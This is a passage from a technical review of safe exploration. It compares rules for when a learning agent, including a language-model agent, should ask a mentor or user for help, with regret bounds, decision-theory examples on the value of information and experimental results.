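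The first reduction limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a learner predicts the mentor's action, always sees the right answer afterwards, and makes at most 5 mistakes in 1,000 steps. If it instead learns from only 1,000 randomly chosen steps out of 10,000, it makes at most 5 × 10,000/1,000 = 50 mistakes on average over all 10,000.

The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent takes a wrong action without asking only if the mentor has taken that action in a state within 0.001 of the current one. Each such mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, so 50 of them add at most 0.05.

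In the third reduction, a catastrophe is a move to a state that the mentor's action would not have led to. The total probability of this is at most 0.05, and the agent can lose at most 10,000 afterwards, so it loses at most 500 on average. It also loses at most 1 from each mistake itself, or 50 altogether, so its regret is at most 550.

The agent makes about 1,000 random queries. It also makes up to about 2,000 queries in unfamiliar states, since it takes roughly 1,000 stored states per action to cover the range from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.001. Together, these queries could account for nearly a third of all steps. If two numbers described each state, covering the range at this spacing would take about a million stored states per action, so the agent would have to use a larger ε.

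### How the guarantee weakens with dimension

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Both the regret and the number of queries are then at most proportional to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on L, the policy class and how spread out the states are. Both therefore grow more slowly than T, and the agent eventually needs almost no help. How soon this happens depends on n:

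| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | Bound for T = 10,000 | Steps until the bound is 10% of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 2,154 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 4,642 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 6,579 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 9,554 | 10²⁰² |

At a million steps per second, 10²² steps take about 300 million years. The query bound also contains the range of the states raised to the power n, so in five dimensions, a range of 10 instead of 1 makes that term 100,000 times as large.

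The exponent seems to be so high because the agent has to cover a space with many dimensions, not because mistakes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for tasks with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

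The agent also needs to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class can't be too rich. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that without this limit, an agent in the worst case either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes one.

One sufficient limit is a finite Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This excludes even simple rules of the form "act if the reading is above some threshold", because an adversary can keep choosing readings in the range where the learner is still unsure. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues assume instead that the states are partly random, so that no small set of states can be too likely. A finite VC dimension is then enough. This is the largest number of states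 on which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of two actions. Threshold rules meet this condition because their VC dimension is 1.

### Asking when hypotheses disagree about safety

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, needs no distance between states because it assumes a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the advisor (Kosoy's term for the mentor) behaves. The agent uses posterior sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at the start of each interval. It takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list, and otherwise delegates the step to the advisor. It drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes too low.

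The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent can therefore eventually perform much better than its advisor. For example, in a bandit without traps, an advisor that chooses at random is sane, and the agent still learns the best action. The method of Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor.

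Kosoy measures the horizon by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The bound on regret grows with the horizon to the power 3/4, and the bound on the number of delegations grows with the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of 10,000, these factors are 1,000 and 10. Both bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, which adds a factor of about 32 for ten hypotheses. Because of this factor alone, the regret bound for ten hypotheses is informative only for horizons above a million steps.

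In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019), the agent asks a different kind of question. It specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a record of what happens when someone follows that policy. In a large class of MDPs with traps, regret over T steps grows only with √T, and the number of rollout steps with log T. Ignoring constants, these are 100 and about 9 for 10,000 steps. However, Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both grow in proportion to T. Someone must also be able to run the policy without causing the damage the agent is trying to avoid, which in practice probably requires a good simulator.

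### Asking when the mentor might do better

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow the environment to depend on its entire history, so no state has to repeat. Their agent has a posterior over world-models, which are possible descriptions of how the environment works. It takes the most probable ones until they cover a share β of the posterior, and follows the policy whose worst result among them is best. To decide whether to ask, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It asks if

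X > Y + Z,

where Y is the worst-case value of its own policy and Z is random noise that is always positive. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If Y is 0.4, the agent asks with probability 25% when X is 0.9 and 5% when X is 0.5. It always asks when Y is 0, because every policy might then be worthless.

Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking approaches zero, though Cohen and Hutter don't prove how quickly. They also show that the agent is unlikely to cause anything unprecedented on its own. For any event E that is not too complex to compute, the probability that the agent makes E happen for the first time without the mentor is at most

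(1 − β) / (c_E × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c_E is the relative weight of a second model, which agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. No evidence can distinguish the two models before E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the second one into account and avoids E. The designers don't need to know what E is. But the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1% and c_E is 0.1%, keeping the risk to at most 1% requires β = 0.9999999.

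### Asking for information about the mentor

Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose as an alternative to trying everything, asks according to how much it expects to learn from the mentor. It considers letting the mentor act for 1 step, 2 steps and so on. For m steps, it calculates the expected information gain, which covers both the environment and the mentor's policy, and turns this into a probability:

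min(1, η × gain / m),

where η sets how readily the agent asks. The probability of asking is a weighted average of these values over different lengths and recent starting points. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, there is only so much to learn, and the probability approaches zero.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than its mentor. It also did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. This rule makes only the exploration safe. When Mentee isn't asking, it maximizes expected reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could then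 lead it to destroy itself.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, remove this risk by having the agent only imitate the mentor, whom they call the demonstrator. The agent keeps a set of leading models of the mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If two models are each certain of a different action, it always asks.

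Their test imitates a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching that client's tastes. With about half a million possible models, the agent asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Clients made requests in three eighths of these steps, so the agent asked on roughly 4% of requests, and no client left in 20 runs. The theoretical limit on asking is far looser than this result. It applies to the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and for this test it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start out equally likely. Even an agent that asked at every step would stay within that limit for longer than any real task could last.

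The same paper proves that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, as long as the demonstrator's true policy remains among the leading models. The upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, roughly with the cube of a logarithm, so the guarantee gives little protection against moderately rare accidents. The true policy also has to be in the initial class of models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic for a human demonstrator.

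### When the mentor is wrong or the danger looks familiar

All these agents depend on the mentor to avoid traps, but the mentor's mistakes affect them differently. In Kosoy's method, if the advisor takes a trap action even once, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never do so, and may then regard the action as safe. Under the familiarity rule, the agent stores the mistake and can repeat it in any state within ε of the one where the mentor made it. This isn't a failure under the regret bound, because the mentor would have made the same mistake.

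Cohen and Hutter give a reason to ask a mentor for a demonstration instead of approval. A mentor may not see that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous, even though they would never have carried it out themselves. This matters for designs like the off-switch game, where the human judges the machine's plan. The disadvantage of demonstrations is that the mentor has to know how to do the task, not just how to judge a plan for it.

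The familiarity rule also fails if a dangerous state looks like a safe one. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly, and they compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. If the measure misses a relevant difference, the harm from a mistake is no longer limited to Lε, and failing to ask once can ruin the rest of the task. They also cite a proof that without local generalization, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case even if the mentor's policy is simple, so learning that policy better can't make up for a bad measure of similarity.

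Distances can also mislead agents that plan without a mentor. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that score a plan by how far its results are from the goal. If the distance between any two states is the same in both directions, an irreversible outcome adds at most 3H to the score of a plan of length H. A planner that looks 5 steps ahead then adds at most 15 for an outcome that ruins the remaining 1,000 steps, so it may prefer a risky shortcut to a longer safe route.

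### When nobody answers

In these models, the mentor is always available and answers before the agent has to act. A surgeon or a backup driver might manage this, but a supervisor who takes an hour to reply can't. Without an answer, the agents have different options:

| Agent | What it can do without an answer |
|---|---|
| Familiarity rule | Repeat what the mentor did in a nearby state |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | Take any action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis |
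| Pessimistic agent | Follow the policy with the best worst case, unless its value is 0 |
| Mentee | Maximize expected reward, without a safety check |
| Imitator | Take an action that every leading model considers possible |

The familiarity rule gives the agent nothing to do in a completely new state, and the other options are safe only if the agent's models are right, so the agent needs a fallback from another source. In the trap version of the running example, the fallback is the old action, which the agent already knows is safe. The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* can always do nothing. Designers should provide a fallback wherever they can, but which action is safe depends on the task. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot but may be deadly for a car on a motorway.

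### Putting a price on a question

Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of queries as separate goals because they see no clear way to choose the exchange rate between them. If each query costs c, the exchange rate is known, and their proof gives a rough idea of how many queries to make. Suppose one number describes each state and the agent makes m queries, half of them at random and half in unfamiliar states. Leaving out constants, it makes 2T/m mistakes, each of which adds 2/m to the risk of losing up to T. The total cost is

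cm + 4T²/m².

With 10,000 steps and c = 1, the best number of queries is about 930 and the total is about 1,390. If c rises to 8, the agent should make half as many queries, and the total quadruples. In the active bandit, the same rise in c only doubled the total, because the agent could make fewer queries without losing as much reward. These figures come from upper bounds, so they show how the total grows rather than what it would be for a real agent.

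A single threshold ε also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An agent that follows the familiarity rule asks about a new room even if nothing in it can break. If the designers know where mistakes do little harm, they could allow a larger ε there and save the mentor's time for states with possible traps.

The agent may also be able to get help after a mistake instead of asking before it. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot can push an object out of reach, and a person can then reset the scene. Suppose someone can free the agent in the running example from the trap at a cost of r, and the agent loses no rounds. Trying the new action then earns 6.7 − 0.6r on average, so asking first is worth 0.3 + 0.6r. Once r is above about 2.8, hedging earns more than trying the action, so the value of asking stays at 2.

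## How worst-case caution changes the value of an answer

The earlier calculations valued an answer by its average result, using a 0.4 probability that the new action is good, even when the agent's best alternative was to hedge. But an agent may hedge because it doesn't trust any single probability. Suppose it knows only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Under the maximin rule, the agent finds each option's lowest expected reward across that range and picks the option for which it is highest. In a single round, the lowest expected reward is 0.1 for the new action and 0.5 for the old one.

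The agent can value a truthful answer in the same way. If the new action is good with probability p, an agent that hears the truth first earns 0.5 + 0.5p on average. The lowest of these values is at p_low, the bottom of the range. Without the answer, the agent is sure of only 0.5 or p_low, whichever is higher. The answer is therefore worth

0.5 + 0.5 × p_low − max(0.5, p_low)

a round.

| Range of probabilities | Value to a maximin agent | Value to an agent that uses the midpoint |
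|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

In this example, the maximin agent behaves exactly like an agent that is sure the probability is p_low. An answer is worth most at a probability of 0.5, where the two actions tie. Caution lowers the value of an answer if it moves the agent's probability away from 0.5, and raises it if it moves the probability closer. In the top row, the agent knows nothing about the new action but still won't accept a query cost to learn the truth, because in its worst case the expert is certain to answer "bad".

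Caution also raises the accuracy the agent needs from an expert. A fallible expert is useful to this agent only if the expert's accuracy is above 1 − p_low. For the range from 0.1 to 0.7, the threshold is 90%, compared with 60% for an agent that uses the midpoint. If an 80% accurate expert answers "good", the range shifts to 0.31 to 0.90, and the maximin agent still keeps the old action.

These values assume that the agent must commit to one action. The next table compares the ten-round totals when the agent can also explore, again with a range from 0.1 to 0.7:

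| | Midpoint (0.4) | Maximin (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 5 | 5 |
| Explore, if a bad trial costs one round | 6.7 | 5.05 |
| Explore, if a bad trial is a trap | 4 | 1 |
| Ask | 7 − c | 5.5 − c |
| Most it should pay if a bad trial costs one round | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Most it should pay if a bad trial is a trap | 2 | 0.5 |

If the agent can recover from a bad trial, caution raises the highest query cost it should accept from 0.3 to 0.45, because caution reduces the value of a trial by more than it reduces the value of an answer. If a bad trial is a trap, caution lowers that maximum from 2 to 0.5, so the agent becomes less willing to ask when an answer is most useful.

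### Paying not to know

In the running example, an answer can be worthless to the maximin agent but not harmful, because the lowest probability is the worst case whatever the expert says. Bradley and Steele give an example in which the worst case depends on the answer.

The example reuses the earlier bet on a marble drawn from one of two urns, where black wins 3 and white loses 1. This time the urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin again selects the urn.

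If x is the fraction of black marbles in X, the fraction in Y is 1 − x. The two average to 0.5 for any x, so the probability of black is exactly 0.5. The bet is therefore worth 1, as before, and a maximin agent takes it.

If the agent first learns that the coin selected X, the probability of black is x, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The bet is then worth 4x − 1, which ranges from −1 to 3, so a maximin agent declines it and gets 0. If the coin selected Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4x, which has the same range, so the agent declines again. Because it can foresee this, it would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn the coin selected.

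This widening of a precise probability into a range is called dilation. Here it happens whichever urn the coin selects. The agent's ignorance about X and its ignorance about Y cancel out until it learns from the answer which urn was selected.

Good's theorem, under which free information can't lower expected utility, still holds for each value of x separately. Bradley and Steele explain the conflict by picturing the agent as a committee. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in Y. Acting alone, each would value the information at 0.5, as in the earlier example, because Mrs. Black would bet only on X and Mr. White only on Y. But the committee follows its most pessimistic member and will decline the bet in either case, so both members agree that it is better not to get the information.

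### Three replies

Bradley and Steele reply by favoring a more permissive decision rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every plausible distribution. They prove that this rule always permits the agent to accept free information, but it also permits the agent to pay to avoid it. Mrs. Black can't predict what the committee will do after it learns the urn, so for her the result of learning could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. Paying not to learn gives 1 minus the payment, which falls inside that range for any payment up to 1.5. An agent would need a further rule to choose between the permitted options, and if that rule is maximin, the original problem returns.

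Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better. A rule that ranks every pair of options, as maximin does, must violate independence, which implies that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than one between B and C. In the urn example, A is declining to bet on a marble from X, B is betting on it, and C is betting on a marble from Y. Maximin ranks A above B, but it ranks the toss between B and C, which is worth 1, above the toss between A and C, which could be worth as little as −0.5. If the agent sees how the coin landed before choosing between A and B, it will choose A and end up with the combination it ranks lower, so it would rather choose without seeing the coin. Any such reversal gives the agent a reason to pay to avoid information.

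Another reply is to commit to a plan before the answer arrives. In the urn example, the agent can decide to bet no matter which urn the coin selects. This plan is worth exactly 1 for every x, so learning the urn does no harm. More generally, an agent that plans ahead can always choose a plan that ignores the answer, so its best worst-case result can't fall. But the agent may then have to make a bet that looks unacceptable once it has the answer. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he couldn't trust what he would do once he heard the sirens. For software this seems the most practical reply, since a designer can make the program follow its plan. However, finding the best plan for all possible answers usually takes more computing than finding the best action after one answer.

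The last reply is to accept the result. Bradley and Steele conclude that it can be rational to pay to avoid free information, as long as a decision rule never requires it. Molinari (2023) argues in *Trust the Evidence* that agents with sets of probabilities still value evidence in a weaker sense, because they defer to their better-informed selves. This reply may answer the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help a designer whose agent turns down useful answers.

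### When judging after the answer is safe

Whether an agent needs to plan ahead depends on its set of probability distributions. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) compares two kinds of cautious agent. One chooses its whole plan in advance by the worst case, and the other waits for the data and then chooses by the worst case under its updated beliefs. Lim assumes that all the agent's distributions agree on how likely each answer is, as they do for the urns, where each urn has a probability of 0.5.

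Lim's test for the agent that waits uses the sets of beliefs it could hold after each possible answer. One belief is drawn from each set, in every possible combination, and each combination is averaged using the probabilities of the answers. The agent passes if these averages exactly reproduce its original set of beliefs. The urn example fails because the probability of black could be 0 after X and also 0 after Y, so one of the averages is 0, while the original set contained only 0.5. The agent judges each case separately, so it guards against the possibility that neither urn contains any black marbles, although it knows that there are ten.

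Lim proves that a set passes the test exactly when it meets two conditions on the groups of possibilities that the data can't tell apart. All distributions in the set must agree on each group's probability, and what the agent believes within one group must not limit what it may believe within another. For the urns, the groups are "a marble from X" and "a marble from Y", and the known total of ten black marbles links the agent's beliefs within them. If each urn could instead contain any number of black marbles, the set would pass. The bet's value would then already range from −1 to 3 before the agent learned the urn. The agent would decline the bet whether or not it learned the urn, so it would have no reason to avoid the answer.

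In Lim's example, a study indicates whether a new policy's average effect was −2 or 2 in the population studied, and each is equally likely beforehand. The effect in the population that matters may differ from this by up to 1. The decision maker also believes the expected effect there is zero overall, so if it is −t in the bad case, it must be t in the good case, with t between 1 and 3. Approving the policy whatever the study finds therefore has an expected effect of 0.

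Suppose the study is right 80% of the time. After a discouraging result, the worst case is t = 3, which gives an expected effect of −1.8. After an encouraging result, the worst case is t = 1, which gives 0.6. These average −0.6, so approving regardless looks harmful, even though its expected effect is 0 under the decision maker's own beliefs. This error grows as the study becomes more accurate.

When a set does have the right structure, Lim proves that better data is never worth less, whatever the decision. Data is better than other data if adding noise to it could produce the other data. Having no data is the least informative case, so an agent whose set has this structure never gains by avoiding a free answer. Designers can build such a set by taking a best guess for each group and allowing a limited deviation within each group separately. A single limit on the total deviation generally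 doesn't work, because it also lets the probabilities of the groups vary.

The theorem does not cover the running example, where the agent's distributions disagree about how likely the expert is to answer "good".

### What people pay for answers

Experiments with people have found both effects of caution: paying more for an answer and refusing a free one. Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, ran three laboratory experiments to find out why people explore too little. In the first, participants choosing among uncertain options experimented less than they should have, although experimenting was free and the options were equally risky. The second asked participants for each option's Gittins index, the sure payment per round that would be as good as the freedom to try the option and drop it later. It tested whether people explore too little because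 they are impatient for reward, and the results didn't fit that explanation well.

The third experiment tested ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. In the published version, Anderson (2012) asked participants for a Gittins index and for the most they would pay to learn an option's true average, for six two-action bandits. The indexes were significantly lower than optimal, so participants undervalued what they could learn by trying an option themselves. The amounts they would pay were significantly higher than optimal, so they overvalued being told the average.

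The running example shows how caution can produce both errors. With a range from 0.1 to 0.7 and no trap, the maximin agent values a trial at only 0.05 more than hedging, compared with 1.7 for the midpoint agent, yet it will give up 0.45 for an answer, compared with the midpoint agent's 0.3. But caution may not be the whole explanation. Ambiguity aversion predicts that participants' errors would change with small changes in the averages and their spread, but they changed with the number of rounds instead. Anderson concludes that mental shortcuts probably contributed too.

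Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested whether people would give up money to avoid information. Their 115 participants in Heidelberg bet on a ball from an urn with 21 balls:

| Balls | Color | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | green | 1 |
| 5 | blue | 2 |
| 11, in unknown proportions | green or blue | 3 if green, 4 if blue |

Participants could bet that the number would be low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). A winning bet paid €10 and a losing one €4. A high number has a probability of exactly 11/21, because the unknown proportions don't affect the total. But if a participant learns whether the ball is green or blue, the probability of a high number could be anything from 0 to 11/16 in either case.

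Each participant chose one bet without knowing the color and another, on an identical urn, after learning the color. The second bet paid €0.50 more whether it won or lost. Participants then decided which bet to keep, and 61.7% kept the one they had chosen without knowing the color, giving up the extra €0.50.

The maximin rule can explain this choice. Suppose a participant thinks that between four and seven balls are marked 3. If the ball is green, the worst case is four 3s among nine green balls. If it is blue, the worst case is four 4s among nine blue balls. These worst cases can't both be true, since four 3s would mean seven 4s. Under this rule, the information lowers the chance of winning from 11/21 to 4/9, a loss worth about €0.48. A participant who considered every split possible would give up as much as €1.27.

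Separate bets showed which participants were averse to ambiguity, and 76.9% of that group avoided the information. However, they made up only 42.3% of the people who avoided it, and just over half of the avoiders showed no dislike of ambiguity in the bets. So the maximin rule seems to explain part of the result, but far from all of it. The journal version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), reports that information has a negative value when it prevents the unknowns from canceling out. It adds that neither a dislike of complexity nor doubts about the information's reliability can reproduce the results.

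### When a cautious agent should hire an expert

These experiments concern a single purchase of information, but *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) considers an agent that can keep exploring for as long as it likes. One action yields reward at a known rate r, and the other at either a low or a high rate, hidden by noise. The agent assigns a single probability p to the high rate, but it doesn't trust its model of the noise. It plans as if an opponent could shift the noise against it, subject to a penalty α for large shifts. A smaller α lets the opponent shift the noise more, which makes the agent more cautious.

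Pourbabaee shows that this caution has the same effect as a fixed charge of

σ²δ / (2α)

per unit of time on the uncertain action, where σ is the size of the noise and δ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. The charge doesn't depend on p. The agent tries the uncertain action as long as p is above the cutoff

(λ − 1)η / (λ − η).

Here η is the probability at which the uncertain action, after the charge, would match the safe one if the agent learned nothing from trying it. The number λ is greater than 1 and rises with noise and impatience. It puts the cutoff below η because trying the action also provides information.

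In Pourbabaee's example, the safe action yields 0.2, the uncertain one yields 0 or 1, σ is 0.4 and δ is 0.9. Without caution, the agent explores whenever p is above about 0.05. With α = 0.14, the charge is 0.51 and the cutoff rises to 0.32.

The agent can also hire an expert who sends a continuous, noisy signal about the true rate. It trusts its model of the expert's errors, so it does not discount this information out of caution. The cutoff then rises further, to 0.64, because the agent can learn from the expert while it collects the safe reward. The expert also raises the cutoff for an agent without this caution, from 0.05 to 0.15, so less exploration after hiring an expert is not in itself a sign of excessive caution.

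The formulas also show what the expert is worth, as an average reward per unit of time:

| Probability of the high rate | Value of the expert without caution | Value of the expert with α = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.074 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

When the uncertain action looks bad, caution lowers the value of the expert, because the agent is unlikely ever to use the action. When the action is more likely to be good, caution raises the expert's value, because the agent now expects to lose more by exploring and can learn from the expert with less loss. The cautious agent gains most from an expert when the probability that the action is good is about 0.47, compared with about 0.2 for an agent without this caution. Pourbabaee advises hiring the expert when the agent would otherwise try the uncertain action without strong evidence for it. This depends on the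 agent trusting the expert's signal more than its own observations. If it distrusted both equally, the expert would probably be worth less.

The calculation gets harder with several uncertain actions. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022) prove in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* that an uncertainty-averse agent can still give each action its own index and choose the action with the best index. The proof requires the actions to be independent and uses a somewhat relaxed definition of optimality.

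### Checking whether a cautious agent refuses useful answers

Designers can test an agent by offering it a truthful answer together with a small payment for accepting it. If the agent declines, it is giving up money to avoid information, and dilation is the likely cause. To confirm this, designers can write down the worst case behind the agent's choice after each possible answer. If those worst cases can't all be true at once, like two urns that both lack black marbles, the agent should commit to a plan before it hears the answer, or use a set of probabilities that meets Lim's condition.

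An agent that accepts free answers may still undervalue them. To check, designers can raise the query cost until the agent stops asking, then compare that cost with the answer's value at several probabilities within the agent's range. If the agent asks only when answers are free, the lowest probability in its range may be too low. In the trap version of the running example, raising that probability from 0 to 0.1 raises the highest query cost the agent accepts from 0 to 0.5, so the evidence for the lowest probability is worth checking.

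Using different rules for acting and asking may be better still. Cohen and Hutter's agent already does this by comparing its own worst case with the mentor's value in a world drawn from its posterior. Similarly, Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm is pessimistic about unseen rewards except in the episodes in which it looks for them.

In the trap version, an agent could act by the maximin rule but value answers at the midpoint of its range. It would then give up as much as 2 in reward for an answer, instead of 0.5. If the true probability is 0.1, it gives up at most 1.5 more than the answer is worth and still avoids the trap. If the true probability is 0.7, the answer is worth 3.5, and an agent that refuses to give up more than 0.5 could lose up to 3 by not asking.

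## Deciding when a language-model agent should ask its user

So far the agent has been given its possible rewards and a probability, or a range of probabilities, for each case, but a language-model agent usually has neither. If a user asks only for a flight to London, the agent isn't told their budget or whether they mind layovers, and no formula gives the harm of a bad booking. The agent has to estimate all of these before it can work out whether a question is worth asking.

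### Estimating the value of a question

Dong and colleagues get the estimates by prompting the language model itself. Each time the agent could ask something, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases, and states a probability for each.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer if each possibility were true. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
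4. It adds each possible answer to the conversation as if the user had given it, and states its probabilities again.
5. It puts these estimates into the formula for sample information and subtracts the query cost c.

The agent asks the best question, receives the user's real answer and repeats the process until no question has a positive net value or it reaches a preset limit.

Step 4 is the weak point, because the model gives new probabilities without calculating them. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, average to the probability before asking. A language model's estimates may not. Suppose the model gives the new action in the running example a probability of 0.4 of being good. It also gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and would move to 0.8 after "yes" and 0.3 after "no", which average 0.55 instead of 0.4. An agent that must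 commit to one action would value this answer at 0.15 a round. But if 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 are all correct, the probability of "yes" is only 0.2, and the answer is worth 0.06 a round. Over ten rounds, the agent would accept a query cost of up to 1.5 for an answer worth 0.6.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If the model outputs a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.4, the agent values a truthful answer at 0.5 over ten rounds, which is less than the query cost of 1, so it doesn't ask. It then commits to the new action, expecting 9, but earns 4 on average, whereas asking would have earned an average of 6 after subtracting the query cost.

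### Results on four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the animal game, the agent identifies one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. In the diagnosis task, it identifies one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the flight task, the agent sees a user's choices in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer. In the shopping task, it buys a product from a simulated website after the researchers remove details such as size and color from the request.

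They compared the method with four others: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They tried several settings for the number of questions and the threshold, while their method needed no tuning. By their count, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The two clear failures came at high query costs. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of the animal game and the diagnosis task. The totals correspond to ten animal games, worth 1 each, and one diagnosis, worth 10.

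| Query cost | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

The gain of 1.36 at a cost of 0.05 is the largest that Dong and colleagues report, but their appendix gives scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same setting, a gain of only 0.26. Elsewhere, the method sometimes scored slightly below simpler strategies. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the mixture, while using every available question scored 14.40. In the shopping task at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while never asking scored 0.54. The count of 18 presumably treats such differences as ties.

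The loss in the last row of the table most likely occurred because the model overestimated how much its questions would help. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain more than c, so on average it can't do worse than an agent that never asks. Looking only one question ahead doesn't explain the loss, since that mistake leads to too few questions.

GPT-4.1 also responded very little to the query cost. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, its average number of questions per animal game fell from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

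The method did respond to stakes. In one diagnosis at a query cost of 0.05, the agent was 90% confident after nine questions in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. A rule that stops at 90% confidence would have ended the questioning there. The agent still valued another question at 0.70, so it continued, and after 13 questions it changed its diagnosis to constipation. In an animal game with the same query cost, it stopped when it was 55% confident in the correct animal, because the value of another question did not exceed the query cost.

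A later test by a different group was less favorable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for shopping and customer service, ran it with eight models, and found that it didn't reduce the burden on users. In a follow-up with three GPT models, agents with and without the method had the same limit on questions. At equal burden on the user, agents using the method earned 4.6 fewer points of reward out of 100. This version of the method compares the information a question would give about the user's needs with a threshold, but doesn't consider how much the answer would improve the agent's decision. The result is therefore evidence against this shortcut more than against the full calculation.

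### Pricing the decision or only the uncertainty

The same distinction separates the methods that other researchers published later in 2026. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, in which the agent writes several hypotheses about what the user wants, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and scores possible actions against each. The agent asks the user a question when the expected value of acting after an answer, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is higher than the expected value of acting now.

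REVOIR also takes into account that a user may correct a wrong action without being asked. Suppose an agent is 70% sure what the user means, the right action has a reward of 1, and each question or correction reduces the reward by 0.1. If the first action is final, the expected reward is 0.7 for acting and 0.9 for asking. If the user can correct a mistake, the expected reward for acting rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.97, so the agent should act. The running example gave the same result when a person could free the agent from a trap for a small penalty.

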